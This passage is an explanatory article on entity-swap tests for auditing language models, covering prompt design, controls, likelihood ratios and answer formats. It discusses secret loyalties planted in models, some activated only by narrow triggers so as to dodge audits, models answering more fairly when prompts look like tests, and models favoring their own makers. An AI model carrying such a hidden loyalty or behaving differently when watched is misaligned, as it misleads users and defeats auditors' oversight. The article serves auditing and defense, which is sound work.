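# Entity-swap tests of language models: when a difference between names shows deliberate training

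## What an entity-swap test does and what it is asked to prove

An entity-swap test compares a language model's responses to prompts that are identical except for one named entity, such as a company, a politician, a country or a social group. The design resembles the correspondence audit, in which social scientists send employers matching job applications under different names and count the replies. Auditors of language models use the test to look for unequal treatment. Some also hope it can show whether somebody trained a model to favor a particular entity, which is much harder to establish.

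### A worked comparison

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model favors company A. The auditor writes a prompt: "We are a family-owned packaging firm with 300 employees. Company A proposes a merger and would hold 60 percent of the new firm. Should we agree?" A second prompt is identical except that it names company B. A real test would use the names of two actual companies. Two prompts that differ in only one detail are called a minimal pair. The auditor sends each prompt to the model twenty times, and a grader who cannot see the company's name scores every answer from 0 (strongly against the merger) to 10 (strongly in favor). The answers about A average 7.1 and those about B average 5.9.

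A single pair could be a fluke of its wording, so the auditor adds a question about a supply contract, where the averages are 6.4 and 6.0, and one about a joint venture, where they are 5.1 and 5.5. Over the three prompts the mean is 6.2 with A and 5.8 with B. The asymmetry is the difference between these means:

asymmetry = mean score with entity A − mean score with entity B, over the same prompts

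Here it is +0.4, in favor of A, although the joint-venture question went the other way.

The score can be a probability or a choice instead of a grade. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) replaced real names with fictional ones in otherwise fixed text, measured the probability that a model gave to the answer "true", and averaged the difference over 158 items and three prompt templates. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) changed the website named as an item's source, kept the rest of the item the same, and recorded which item an AI agent picked. In both cases, the result is a difference between averages.

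### How a model comes by its responses

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers, so the auditor sent each prompt twenty times. A familiar name may be a single token while an unusual one is split into several, so two names that look equally simple to a reader can be rather different inputs to a model.

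In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. The usual formal goal is to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the training text (*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, 2026). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and billions or trillions of examples. It produces a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering. Given a question, it may continue with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026). But it has still learned a great deal about well-known companies and people, including the tone in which others write about them.

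Fine-tuning, also called post-training, is any later training that shapes behavior. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others, often according to human ratings. The examples or the raters' tastes can introduce a preference for one name, whether or not anyone intended it.

Most people use a language model as part of a larger system. A company usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and may add filters or web search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system built around several models. An auditor who tests a chatbot through its public website is testing the whole system, so a difference between two names may come from the system prompt rather than from training.

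### Secret loyalties and named principals

Worry about secret loyalties has brought entity-swap tests into AI security. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, say that a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the operators, auditors, users or others affected. The actor, whom they call the principal, could be a state, a corporation, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with the means and motive to compromise a model.

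Loyalties in this sense vary in what activates them and in how the model helps the principal. A loyalty may activate only on a narrow trigger, such as a password, or the model may check every conversation for a chance to help. The help may be a single fixed output or whatever the model selects as most useful at the time.

Kwon and colleagues want auditors to test named principals because a loyalty, unlike most faults a model might have, must be to someone. An auditor cannot list every string of text that might be a hidden trigger, but can list the governments, firms and individuals with a plausible reason to plant a loyalty, and start with the most worrying. The paper's abstract calls this a "tractable defensive foothold". For each candidate, the auditor sets up situations that affect the candidate's interests, then repeats them with matched controls, which are entities similar to the candidate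 in every relevant way except the suspected loyalty. Without these controls, a favorable answer is weak evidence of loyalty, because models with no loyalty training can also give loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) observed in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

An entity-swap test is the simplest form of this comparison. But the definition also includes the word "intentionally" and, in effect, "undisclosed", and a table of average scores doesn't show intention or concealment.

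### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who reports an asymmetry may be claiming that the model's responses differ between the entities, that the difference arose in fine-tuning, or that somebody intended it. Each claim needs its own evidence. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, similarly distinguishes the source of a trace, the activity that left it, and the criminal offence. An expert may be able to say that a fiber came from a certain coat without being able to say that its wearer struck anyone, and the court decides whether a blow was a criminal assault. The guidance warns that confusing these levels can produce misleading evidence.

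**The responses differ.** An apparent difference in treatment may come from chance variation between samples or from the grader's own preferences, especially if the grader is another language model. A swap can also change more than the name, for instance when a prompt mentions headquarters in Seattle and only one of the companies is based there. An auditor who tries many prompts and reports only the striking results will find an asymmetry almost anywhere.

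Good design can deal with most of these. For example, Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those same companies, using 25 prompt templates, and used other models as judges to score how favorable the answers were. The stories were real and differed from one another, so they were not minimal pairs. The analysis therefore adjusted for the general effect of each model, story, template and judge, and estimated how much more favorable a company's models were when the story concerned their own maker. On a scale from −1 to 1, the estimate was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Chance would very rarely produce values like these (p < 0.00001 for each, after correction for testing seven companies). The study found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. A separate check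 found no favoritism among the judges.

That is strong evidence of a difference for four companies. On its cause, Finke and Casper write that their experiments reveal nothing.

**The difference arose in fine-tuning.** The main rival explanation is corpus skew, which is uneven content or tone about different entities in the pretraining text. If newspapers have covered company B's failed mergers for ten years, a model may advise against B with no further training on the subject, and the advice may be sound. Responses can also shift because a name is rare or splits into odd tokens, or because of a system prompt. Finke and Casper cite an xAI executive's statement that the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot, once contained a change aimed at sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An outside tester could easily have mistaken the result for a trained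 preference.

The natural remedy is to compare the suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from. A difference between the two is evidence about fine-tuning, but it can be ambiguous. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. It scored each bias much as an entity-swap test does, by subtracting the average response to a neutral prompt from the average response to a matched prompt with a biasing element. In one model, T5, a belief-bias score rose from −0.03 before fine-tuning to 0.50 after it. Someone who saw only those two scores would conclude that the fine-tuning data caused the increase.

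Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned T5 and another model, OLMo, on each other's instruction data, with three random seeds for each combination. Models with the same pretraining were more alike in their overall pattern of biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, though results also varied somewhat between seeds. They interpret this to mean that pretraining leaves latent tendencies that fine-tuning brings out. The models were small and the biases had nothing to do with named companies, so the result may not carry over. It does show that finding a bias only after fine-tuning is different from finding that the fine-tuning data taught it, and anyone alleging deliberate training in fine-tuning has to show that the data taught it.

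**Somebody intended the preference.** A preference that plainly came from the fine-tuning data may still be an accident. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow certain misleading cues, such as an answer suggested in the prompt, while their fine-tuned versions do so far more often. It is hard to imagine developers wanting this. Finke and Casper consider three possible origins, which could act together, for the favoritism they measured. A company may have trained, prompted or configured its models to protect its reputation. It may have produced the favoritism incidentally, for example by training on internal documents written by employees who think well of the company. Or a model that can identify its maker may have acquired the tendency without any direct training toward it. Kwon and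 colleagues mention a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. The model was Grok 4, and xAI called the behavior unintended.

Intent can matter legally as well as morally. A United States executive order in the Federal Register (2025) states that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. An asymmetry between two politicians would not by itself show a breach of that rule, since the rule also depends on intent and openness. Similarly, a preference must be hidden as well as intended to count as a secret loyalty. If a developer published a policy of training its model to recommend the developer's own products, the preference would be intended and trained, but not secret.

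Somebody could deliberately give a model a preference without fine-tuning it, by putting the preference into a system prompt or planting suitable documents in the pretraining text. Kwon and colleagues also discuss attacks that combine pretraining and fine-tuning. Showing that an asymmetry was already present in the base model therefore rules out fine-tuning as its origin, but does not entirely rule out intent. Below, "deliberate training" means fine-tuning that somebody carried out to produce the preference, unless pretraining is mentioned.

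### How much an asymmetry supports deliberate training

The link from an observed asymmetry to a claim about its origin is a comparison of two probabilities:

likelihood ratio = P(asymmetry, if deliberate training took place) ÷ P(asymmetry, if only the rival explanations apply)

A ratio above 1 supports deliberate training over the rivals, a ratio of 1 supports neither, and a ratio below 1 favors the rivals. In the merger example, suppose that 80 percent of models with a planted loyalty to company A would show an asymmetry of at least 0.4. If A gets much better press than B, perhaps 40 percent of ordinary models would show one too, and the ratio is only 2. Now suppose the auditor replaces B with a company similar to A in size, fame and reputation, and only 2 percent of ordinary models would show an asymmetry that large in A's favor. The same result then has a ratio of 40. The ratio rises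 only because the innocent explanations are less likely to produce the result, not because the suspect model has changed, and most of the skill in designing these tests lies in making those explanations less likely to produce it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states the general principle and adds that the absolute size of either probability is irrelevant. A result that deliberate training would produce only one time in ten is still good evidence for it if the rival explanations would produce that result one time in a thousand. The entry also notes that classical statisticians reject this account of evidence, and that some who accept the ratio would use it only where each hypothesis fixes exact probabilities. "Deliberate training" doesn't fix them, since it covers everything from crude advertising to a loyalty triggered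 by a password. The probability of the result under the rival explanations also depends on how much weight each one deserves. In real audits, the numbers will usually be rough estimates, or unavailable. The ratio is still useful because an auditor who uses it has to say how often a model without deliberate training would give the same result.

The very small p-values in *Corporate Loyalty* show that chance is a poor explanation for the scores, which is evidence that the responses differ. They don't show whether the preference was intended, because either an intended or an accidental preference could produce a difference well beyond chance.

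More prompts may not help either. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, points out that positive cases with a shared flaw are correlated, so the evidence they provide levels off as their number grows. If favorable press coverage raises company A's score in every business prompt, using ten thousand prompts instead of a few hundred will measure the increase more precisely but provide no more evidence of its cause.

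A high ratio also does not mean that deliberate training is probable. The Forensic Science Regulator warns experts about this mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, and asks them to state in their reports that strong support for one account over another does not make that account more likely. Judging which is more likely requires all the other evidence, including the base rate, which is the share of models that carry a planted loyalty.

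The size of an asymmetry doesn't show whether it was deliberate, because ordinary training can produce large differences and planted loyalties can produce small ones. The belief bias in T5 reached 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1 after ordinary instruction training, and a model whose training data about a company mostly covers its frauds may well score that company several points below a respectable competitor. Whoever plants a loyalty has reason to keep it narrow, and in most of their audits Lamerton and Roger found little difference between models with planted loyalties and ordinary models. Suppose a loyalty to company A raises the score by 5 points, but only when the user mentions a pending antitrust case, which happens in one prompt in fifty. The asymmetry over the whole set is then 0.1, a quarter of what the three merger-and-contract questions gave for a model we know nothing about yet.

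## Building the pair: what changes when a name changes

In the merger example, the auditor changed only one name. That may still have changed more than one thing for the model, because a company's name is associated with a reputation, a home country and a set of facts. Economists ran into the same problem much earlier, in studies of employers.

### What the résumé experiment measured

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They sent most advertisements two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65 percent of applicants with White-sounding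 names, or about one in 10, and 6.45 percent of those with African-American-sounding names, or about one in 15.

Because the names were assigned at random, schooling and experience were the same on average in both groups, and only the names can explain the gap. Attributing the gap to race requires a further inference. In a footnote, Bertrand and Mullainathan say that their effects are, strictly, about the "racial soundingness of names". Some employers may not have noticed the name, and people called Lakisha or Jamal are not a random sample of African-Americans. The researchers picked distinctive names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked how people perceived them by asking 30 people in public places in Chicago about each one. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American in the records but which many people did not perceive that way.

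Names also signal class. Among girls with the names in the study, 91.7 percent of the White girls had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61.0 percent of the African-American girls. Employers might therefore have been reacting to a poor background. If so, names with better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks within each race and sex, but in all four groups they tended to draw fewer. This is only weak evidence against the class explanation, because each group had just eight or nine usable names and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The same problem arises in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested five language models on job, loan and hospital-triage cases that differed only in the person's name, and which lists social class among the things its design cannot separate from race.

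Callback rates also varied widely among names in the same group. Ebony got callbacks 9.6 percent of the time and Emily 7.9 percent, so an audit with only those two names would have found employers favoring the African-American-sounding one. An audit with only Kristen and Aisha would have found a large gap in the other direction, 13.1 percent to 2.2 percent. Much of this variation may be luck, since each female name went out on only about 200 résumés, but it shows why auditors average over several names per group. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, make the same point about models, noting that a test with one name per group can't separate the effect of the particular name from the effect of the group.

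An auditor who suspects a loyalty to company A cannot average over names in this way. There is only one company A, so every quirk of its name affects the result.

### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a problem that perfect matching does not cure. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), sets it out and proposes a repair. An employer sees some of an applicant's qualities on the résumé and has to guess at the rest. Suppose the employer thinks that the unseen qualities are equally good on average in two groups but vary more in one of them. With normally distributed unseen qualities, the chance of a callback is

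P(callback) = Φ((q + γ) / σ)

where q is how far the visible qualifications stand above the employer's bar (negative if they fall short), γ is any penalty for belonging to the group, σ is the spread of the unseen qualities, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose an employer applies no penalty, so γ is zero for everyone, but σ is 1 for one group and 1.5 for the other. If the résumés fall one unit short of the bar, the callback rates are 16 percent and 25 percent, because a weak applicant needs a large favorable surprise, and these are more common in the group with the wider spread. If the researcher instead chooses résumés one unit above the bar, the rates are 84 percent and 75 percent, so the apparent favoritism reverses because of résumé quality alone.

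Neumark's repair uses résumés of varying quality. A better résumé raises the chance of a callback by less when the spread is wide, so researchers can estimate the ratio of the two groups' spreads by comparing how strongly their callbacks respond to qualifications. They can then use that ratio to estimate γ. The method assumes that a given qualification has the same effect on perceived productivity in both groups, which researchers can partly test if the résumés vary in several respects, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's did. In a simple analysis of their data, the effect of a Black-sounding name on callbacks was −3.0 percentage points. After the correction, the part that reflects how employers value the applicant was between −5.4 and −8.6 points. The simple analysis had missed some of this effect because the spreads differed. The correction strengthens the evidence of discrimination, but it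 depends on an estimated ratio of spreads (1.15 to 1.37) that was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

The same illusion can arise whenever an auditor asks a language model for a yes or a no. If answers about an obscure company vary more than answers about a famous one, the obscure company will get more approvals for bad offers and fewer for good ones, even without favoritism. Averaging graded scores largely avoids this, because the illusion comes from the cutoff between yes and no. An auditor can also write poor, fair and generous versions of the merger offer and check whether the same company comes out ahead in all three.

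### A name on a causal graph

Computer scientists have a formal standard for this kind of comparison. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), call a prediction fair to a person if it would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub> = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub> = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′. Here Ŷ is the prediction, A the protected attribute and X the person's other observed features. The subscript A←a′ is an instruction to set the attribute to a′ in a causal model and recompute everything that depends on it.

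An entity-swap test omits that last step. If a person's neighborhood depends partly on race, the definition requires changing the neighborhood along with the race, but a minimal pair keeps the same address. A model that gives people lower scores because of their postcode could therefore pass every name swap and still be unfair by this definition.

For a company, a small graph of what lies between the name and the answer might look like this:

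```
                 ┌─→ facts the model has learned ───────┐
                 ├─→ tone of past press coverage ───────┤
name in prompt ──┤                                      ├──→ response
                 ├─→ rarity and spelling of the name ───┤
                 └─→ preference added in fine-tuning ───┘
```

An auditor looking for a secret loyalty cares only about the bottom path, but a swap test changes the left-hand end and measures the result at the right, so the asymmetry mixes all four paths. If the effects add, the merger example's +0.4 could be +0.6 from facts and −0.2 from a trained dislike of A. An asymmetry of zero could likewise hide a trained preference that bad press cancels out.

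Some fairness researchers try to measure each path separately. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes switching race at the top of the diagram, following the effect down each path, and keeping only what travels along paths that someone has judged fair. But *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) points out that such methods assume the researcher already has the right graph. The graph above is a sketch, and nobody has a complete one for a real company.

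### Whether an attribute can change alone

A deeper objection is that the comparison makes no sense for some attributes. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) examines the counterfactual view, on which learning whether race caused worse treatment requires asking what would have happened had someone's "race and only their race" been different. Most critics of this view have doubted that anybody could make such a change. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, goes further and rejects the picture of race as a treatment applied to otherwise identical people. She argues that social meanings and practices make up the category, so a researcher who holds all of them fixed can vary only skin. She also argues that discrimination is a concept that both describes and condemns, and that nobody can detect it by finding a counterfactual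 causal effect. In her view, detecting it requires an account of those social meanings and a moral theory of what is fair.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) also challenge the common answer that audits change the perception of race and not race itself. They argue that people's perception of race is often inseparable from their perception of other things that bear on the decision.

A more modest reply survives these arguments. Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* focuses on the signals of race, which an experimenter can change. Whatever race is, Bertrand and Mullainathan printed one name on a résumé instead of another and estimated the effect. The reply is even stronger for a language model. In a bare test without web search, the prompt is all the model receives about the case, and the auditor can change a name in it without changing any other text. The test then estimates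 the effect of a cue in a given set of prompts. The critics are right that it estimates no more than that, and that a causal effect can't show whether the two sides deserved the same treatment.

### When unequal answers are correct

In a hiring audit, two applicants with the same qualifications should get the same reply, so the correct asymmetry is zero. For companies, states and politicians, it may not be zero, because they can differ in ways that matter to the answer. If company A has large cash reserves and company B is close to bankruptcy, a sensible adviser will be warmer about a merger with A. The same adviser will say different things about keeping savings in two national currencies, or about trusting two politicians when a court has convicted one of them of fraud. An auditor who expects zero in these cases will mistake good advice for favoritism. The auditor can also miss a real bias.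 If A's finances alone justify one extra point out of ten, an asymmetry of +0.4 is a tilt against A.

Even when a test swaps people, researchers have to choose questions carefully so that the correct difference between the answers is zero. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used only medical questions whose answer does not depend on the patient's race or sex, legal questions for which the asker's identity is irrelevant, and salary questions that already stated the job, place, education and experience.

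There are two ways to do something similar for companies. One is to put the relevant facts in the prompt, so that the name should add little information. This works only partly. If the model's training data covered a fraud investigation into B, the model ought to mention it, and if the stated facts are true of A but false of B, the prompt conflicts with the training data only when it names B. The other way is to choose tasks in which the company's merits are irrelevant. For example, a customer's angry letter should stay equally angry when translated into Spanish, whichever company the customer is angry with. Better finances at A would not justify consistently milder translations of the letters to A.

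### Choosing the other name

Auditors have three main candidates for the second side of the pair.

A similar real company is the closest to a matched control, because it also has press coverage, a history and a name that looks like a company name. But the auditor can match only on features that come to mind, and some principals have no near equivalent. China, for example, has only one head of state. A single control is also ambiguous, since a gap between A and B may mean the model favors A or dislikes B. Using several controls helps. If the auditor runs the same prompts with nineteen comparable companies, and the model treats none of the twenty specially, A will rank first by chance one time in twenty.

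An anonymous description, such as "a large packaging company", removes the name and its associations, which gives some idea of what the model would advise on the stated facts alone. But a description is also longer and vaguer than a name. The model may ask which company the user means, or become cautious about a partner the user will not name. If the description is detailed enough, the model can still guess the company.

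Replacing a real company's name with an invented one keeps the grammar the same and removes the company's reputation. The test then measures how the model responds to an unfamiliar company, which is rarely the right baseline for a famous one. Invented names are also rare strings, and rarity has its own effects on the output. Their sound may also suggest a country or an industry.

The controls are most useful together. Suppose A scores 6.2 on the merger questions, three similar companies score 5.8, 6.0 and 6.3, and both the anonymous and the invented company score about 5.0. The model then favors well-known partners, and A's score is typical of them. If the three similar companies score around 5.1 instead, A is well above its peers. That gap could come from a loyalty to A or from a real advantage of A's that the auditor failed to match.

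### Keeping the text fixed while mapping the names

Replacing a name is easy in a one-sentence prompt. It is harder in a long news story or a set of posts, where people, places and hashtags all refer to the same event. Having a model write a new version about someone else is a shortcut, and *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, from November 2026, measures its drawbacks.

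The researchers studied whether models accept rumors after reading selected social-media posts about real events. To reduce the influence of what models already knew, they replaced the names of people, places and organizations in the source material with fictional ones and had a model generate the posts again. Acceptance of the rumors fell. The fictional names might have caused the drop, but so might the changes in the posts' wording and selection of details.

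To find out, they built a fixed one-to-one mapping between real and fictional names and applied it in both directions. Posts written from the real material appeared once with their own names and once with fictional ones. Posts written from the renamed material appeared with their fictional names and again with the real names put back. Within each pair, everything but the names stayed the same. For Qwen3-8B, one of the three models they tested, the share of answers that accepted the rumor as true was:

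| Posts written from | Shown with real names | Shown with fictional names |
|---|---|---|
| material with real names | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| material with fictional names | 36.5% | 37.3% |

Nearly all of the 23-point drop from the top left cell to the bottom right comes from the regenerated text. The names account for about one percentage point, as a comparison across the rows shows, but someone who compared only those two cells might well attribute the drop to the names. Across all three models, swapping the names in the posts from real material changed the average probability of "true" by at most 0.013, well under the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Changing the source of the text changed it by 0.21 to 0.23.

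A name matters more when the prompt supplies less information. These models were given the posts and told to judge the evidence. When the researchers removed the posts and asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer from general knowledge, it gave the rumors an average probability of 0.229 with real names and 0.161 with fictional ones. Adding facts to the prompt therefore reduces the influence of reputation, but it may also make a planted preference harder to detect.

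Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar problem in their own data. When they reworded their instructions for a subset of job applications, Black-sounding names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But the two groups had different applications, and the Black-sounding names were on the weaker ones. On shared applications, the effect of the rewording was −0.01. To avoid this problem, every name has to appear in every text.

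### Different cues for the same entity

Even a carefully built pair tests only one way of referring to somebody. Tonneau and colleagues tested how much the choice of cue matters, using 14.8 million prompts and three models (LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2). They signaled that a user was Black or White, male or female, in up to four ways: a first name, a direct statement, an earlier conversation with a user from that group or, for race only, a version of the request in African American Vernacular English. For each prompt, they measured how much adding the cue shifted the answer, then correlated these shifts between cues.

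Results from different lists of names agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of about 0.99), although the lists shared few names. Results from names and direct statements agreed fairly well, at 0.84. Earlier conversations correlated at about 0.7 with the other kinds of cue, and dialect correlated at only 0.49. The type of cue mattered more than the group. Shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 under the same cue, while shifts for the same group correlated at 0.66 under different cues.

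As a result, conclusions about bias were unstable. Across three models and three kinds of advice, eight of the nine combinations had at least two cues that showed racial differences in opposite directions, by more than sampling error would explain. A single-cue audit would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference in 32.4 percent of cases. Dialect caused many of these disagreements, and the dialect comparison is weaker than the others because its White version was standard English with no marker of race. But the cue from earlier conversations also disagreed with the majority in five of the nine combinations.

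Some of this arises because a cue conveys more than group membership. Dialect changes the grammar of the whole request, and an earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and adds a topic. OLMo2 never identified a user writing in dialect as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's, so it was apparently responding to the form of the words. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting each one separately, and checking beforehand what else each cue conveys.

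A prompt can also point to a company through its trading name, legal name, stock ticker, best-known product or chief executive. A broad loyalty to the company should show up under most of these cues, while an effect caused by the name's spelling should disappear when the prompt says "the maker of" a certain product instead. Consistent results across cues are therefore good evidence that the model is responding to the company, but differing results are harder to interpret because someone could have planted a loyalty that activates on one exact string.

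### A checklist for an admissible pair

As it stands, the packaging firm's merger question meets some of these conditions and fails others.

1. The text is identical apart from the name, and every name appears in every text. The merger pair passes, as do the supply-contract and joint-venture questions, because A and B went through all three.

2. Everything else in the prompt is equally plausible of both companies. If A makes cardboard and B makes video games, a merger with a packaging firm is a strange proposal from B, and the model may say so.

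3. A well-informed adviser would give the same answer for both, or the auditor has written down how the answers should differ and why. Here the pair fails, because the prompt gives no price, no debts and no plans for the workforce, and the model has to fill the gaps from what it knows of A and B. A better version would add: "It offers 1.2 times our book value, in cash, and will keep both plants open for five years."

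4. There are several similar companies on the other side, plus an anonymous and an invented one. With B alone, the auditor can't tell a liking for A from a dislike of B.

5. The prompts refer to A in more than one way, and the auditor reports the results for each. The merger prompt uses only the trading name.

6. The offer comes in poor, fair and generous versions. At 0.8, 1.2 and 2 times book value, a real preference for A should keep its sign, though it may shrink where the right answer is obvious.

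7. The auditor has stated in advance what the asymmetry will be an effect of. For the revised pair, it is the effect of writing A's name in place of a comparable company's in a merger offer with stated terms.

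## Measuring the difference: wording, answer format and sampling

To measure a difference with a well-built pair of prompts, the auditor must word the request, choose an answer format, find a grader and decide how many answers to collect. Any of these choices can make a model that treats two companies alike appear to favor one, or hide a real difference in treatment.

### Why a few templates are not enough

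Auditors usually write a prompt as a template, a fixed text with a blank for the name. Filling the blank with A and then with B gives a minimal pair. Templates take longer to write than to fill, so early audits often used fewer than ten.

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested how much measured bias depends on a template's exact wording. They edited templates from published bias tests by hand, keeping the essential content, and measured bias again in the language model RoBERTa. For example, "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]" became "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation". Of 40 edited templates for a sentiment classifier, 13 changed the conclusion. A significant tilt toward men disappeared in nine cases and reversed in one, and a new tilt appeared in three. In a fill-in-the-blank task,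 the model associated 22 percent of positive traits more with men than with women when the template used "is", 67 percent when it used "was", and 6 percent when it used "can be described as".

The wording of each template affects the measured difference, separately from any general preference the model has. The packaging firm's three questions gave differences of +1.2, +0.4 and −0.4 between companies A and B. An auditor who asked only the merger question would have reported +1.2, three times the average, and one who asked only the joint-venture question would have reported a preference for B.

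Newer models have the same problem, but spreading the test over many templates greatly reduces it. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 stereotype statements, using 401 templates that varied the task, the tone and the role given to the model. They then simulated small audits of 200 responses per model. When all 200 responses came from one template, the audit's score differed from the model's overall score by 10.6 percentage points on average. Spreading the responses randomly over the templates reduced the average difference to 1.9 points, and a carefully balanced spread reduced it to 1.8. The overall score is an average over templates the researchers chose, so it is a broad reference point rather than a definitive measure of the model.

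Some of the change under rewording is random. In the same study, 10.5 percent of answers changed across three equivalent wordings, but 6.3 percent changed across three identical calls.

Auditors now often have a model write the templates. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to generate its sentences from keywords, after other models had frequently produced repetitive ones. Someone still has to read the generated templates, because forty versions of one merger scenario are much less useful than forty different business decisions.

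Rewording a published test can also reveal whether a developer has trained a model to pass it, since such a model might look unbiased only under the published wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which had models rate places and the people who live there, checked two commercial models for this and found no sign of it. However, under every variant but one, GPT-6 Luna rated people as less intelligent where infant mortality was higher. The correlation almost disappeared in the variant that gave place names and reversed the rating scale.

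A model may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to testing or to gender. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names, then asked them in a separate session what the request was for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when the applications also differed in quality. An auditor looking for a loyalty therefore has good reason to put the company's name in an ordinary task.

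Scores that ignore direction also need a control that rewords the prompt without swapping the names. These scores count every difference as positive, so random quirks add up instead of canceling out as they can in a signed asymmetry. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models hypothetical violations of international law in which two countries traded the roles of aggressor and target. An AI judge scored how inconsistent the two answers were, from 0 to 15. The score averaged 3.78 for a sample of pairs of countries in conflict or political tension. When the researchers kept the countries in place and reworded only the prompt's opening line, the score was still 2.54, so swapping the countries had added only 1.24 points.

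### Ratings, decisions and rankings

Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit to test whether the answer format changes the result. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. If this pattern were general, two auditors using different formats could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

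They took twelve applications in each of three fields (hiring, lending and hospital triage) and showed each one under 40 names. Five models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four with ties allowed. In hiring, the differences between Black-sounding and White-sounding names were as follows, with positive numbers favoring the Black-sounding names:

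| Answer format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes-or-no shortlisting | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking of four | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |

The reversal did not appear. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons (four groups, three fields and three formats) remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The interval for the rating result in the table excludes zero before correction, but 36 tests would produce one or two such results by chance even if there were no real differences.

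A null result means little unless the test could have detected a real disparity, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. They also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a margin set beforehand. They set the margin at 0.067 positions, the largest ranking disparity in the aid benchmark. After adding 12,000 ranked places to the hiring data, they could rule out a penalty for Black-sounding names larger than 0.052 positions. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions.

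Being listed first improved a ranking by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049. The data are not enough to tell which effect is larger. An auditor who always listed company A first could still have mistaken the effect of list position for a preference for company A.

### Forced choices, ties and option order

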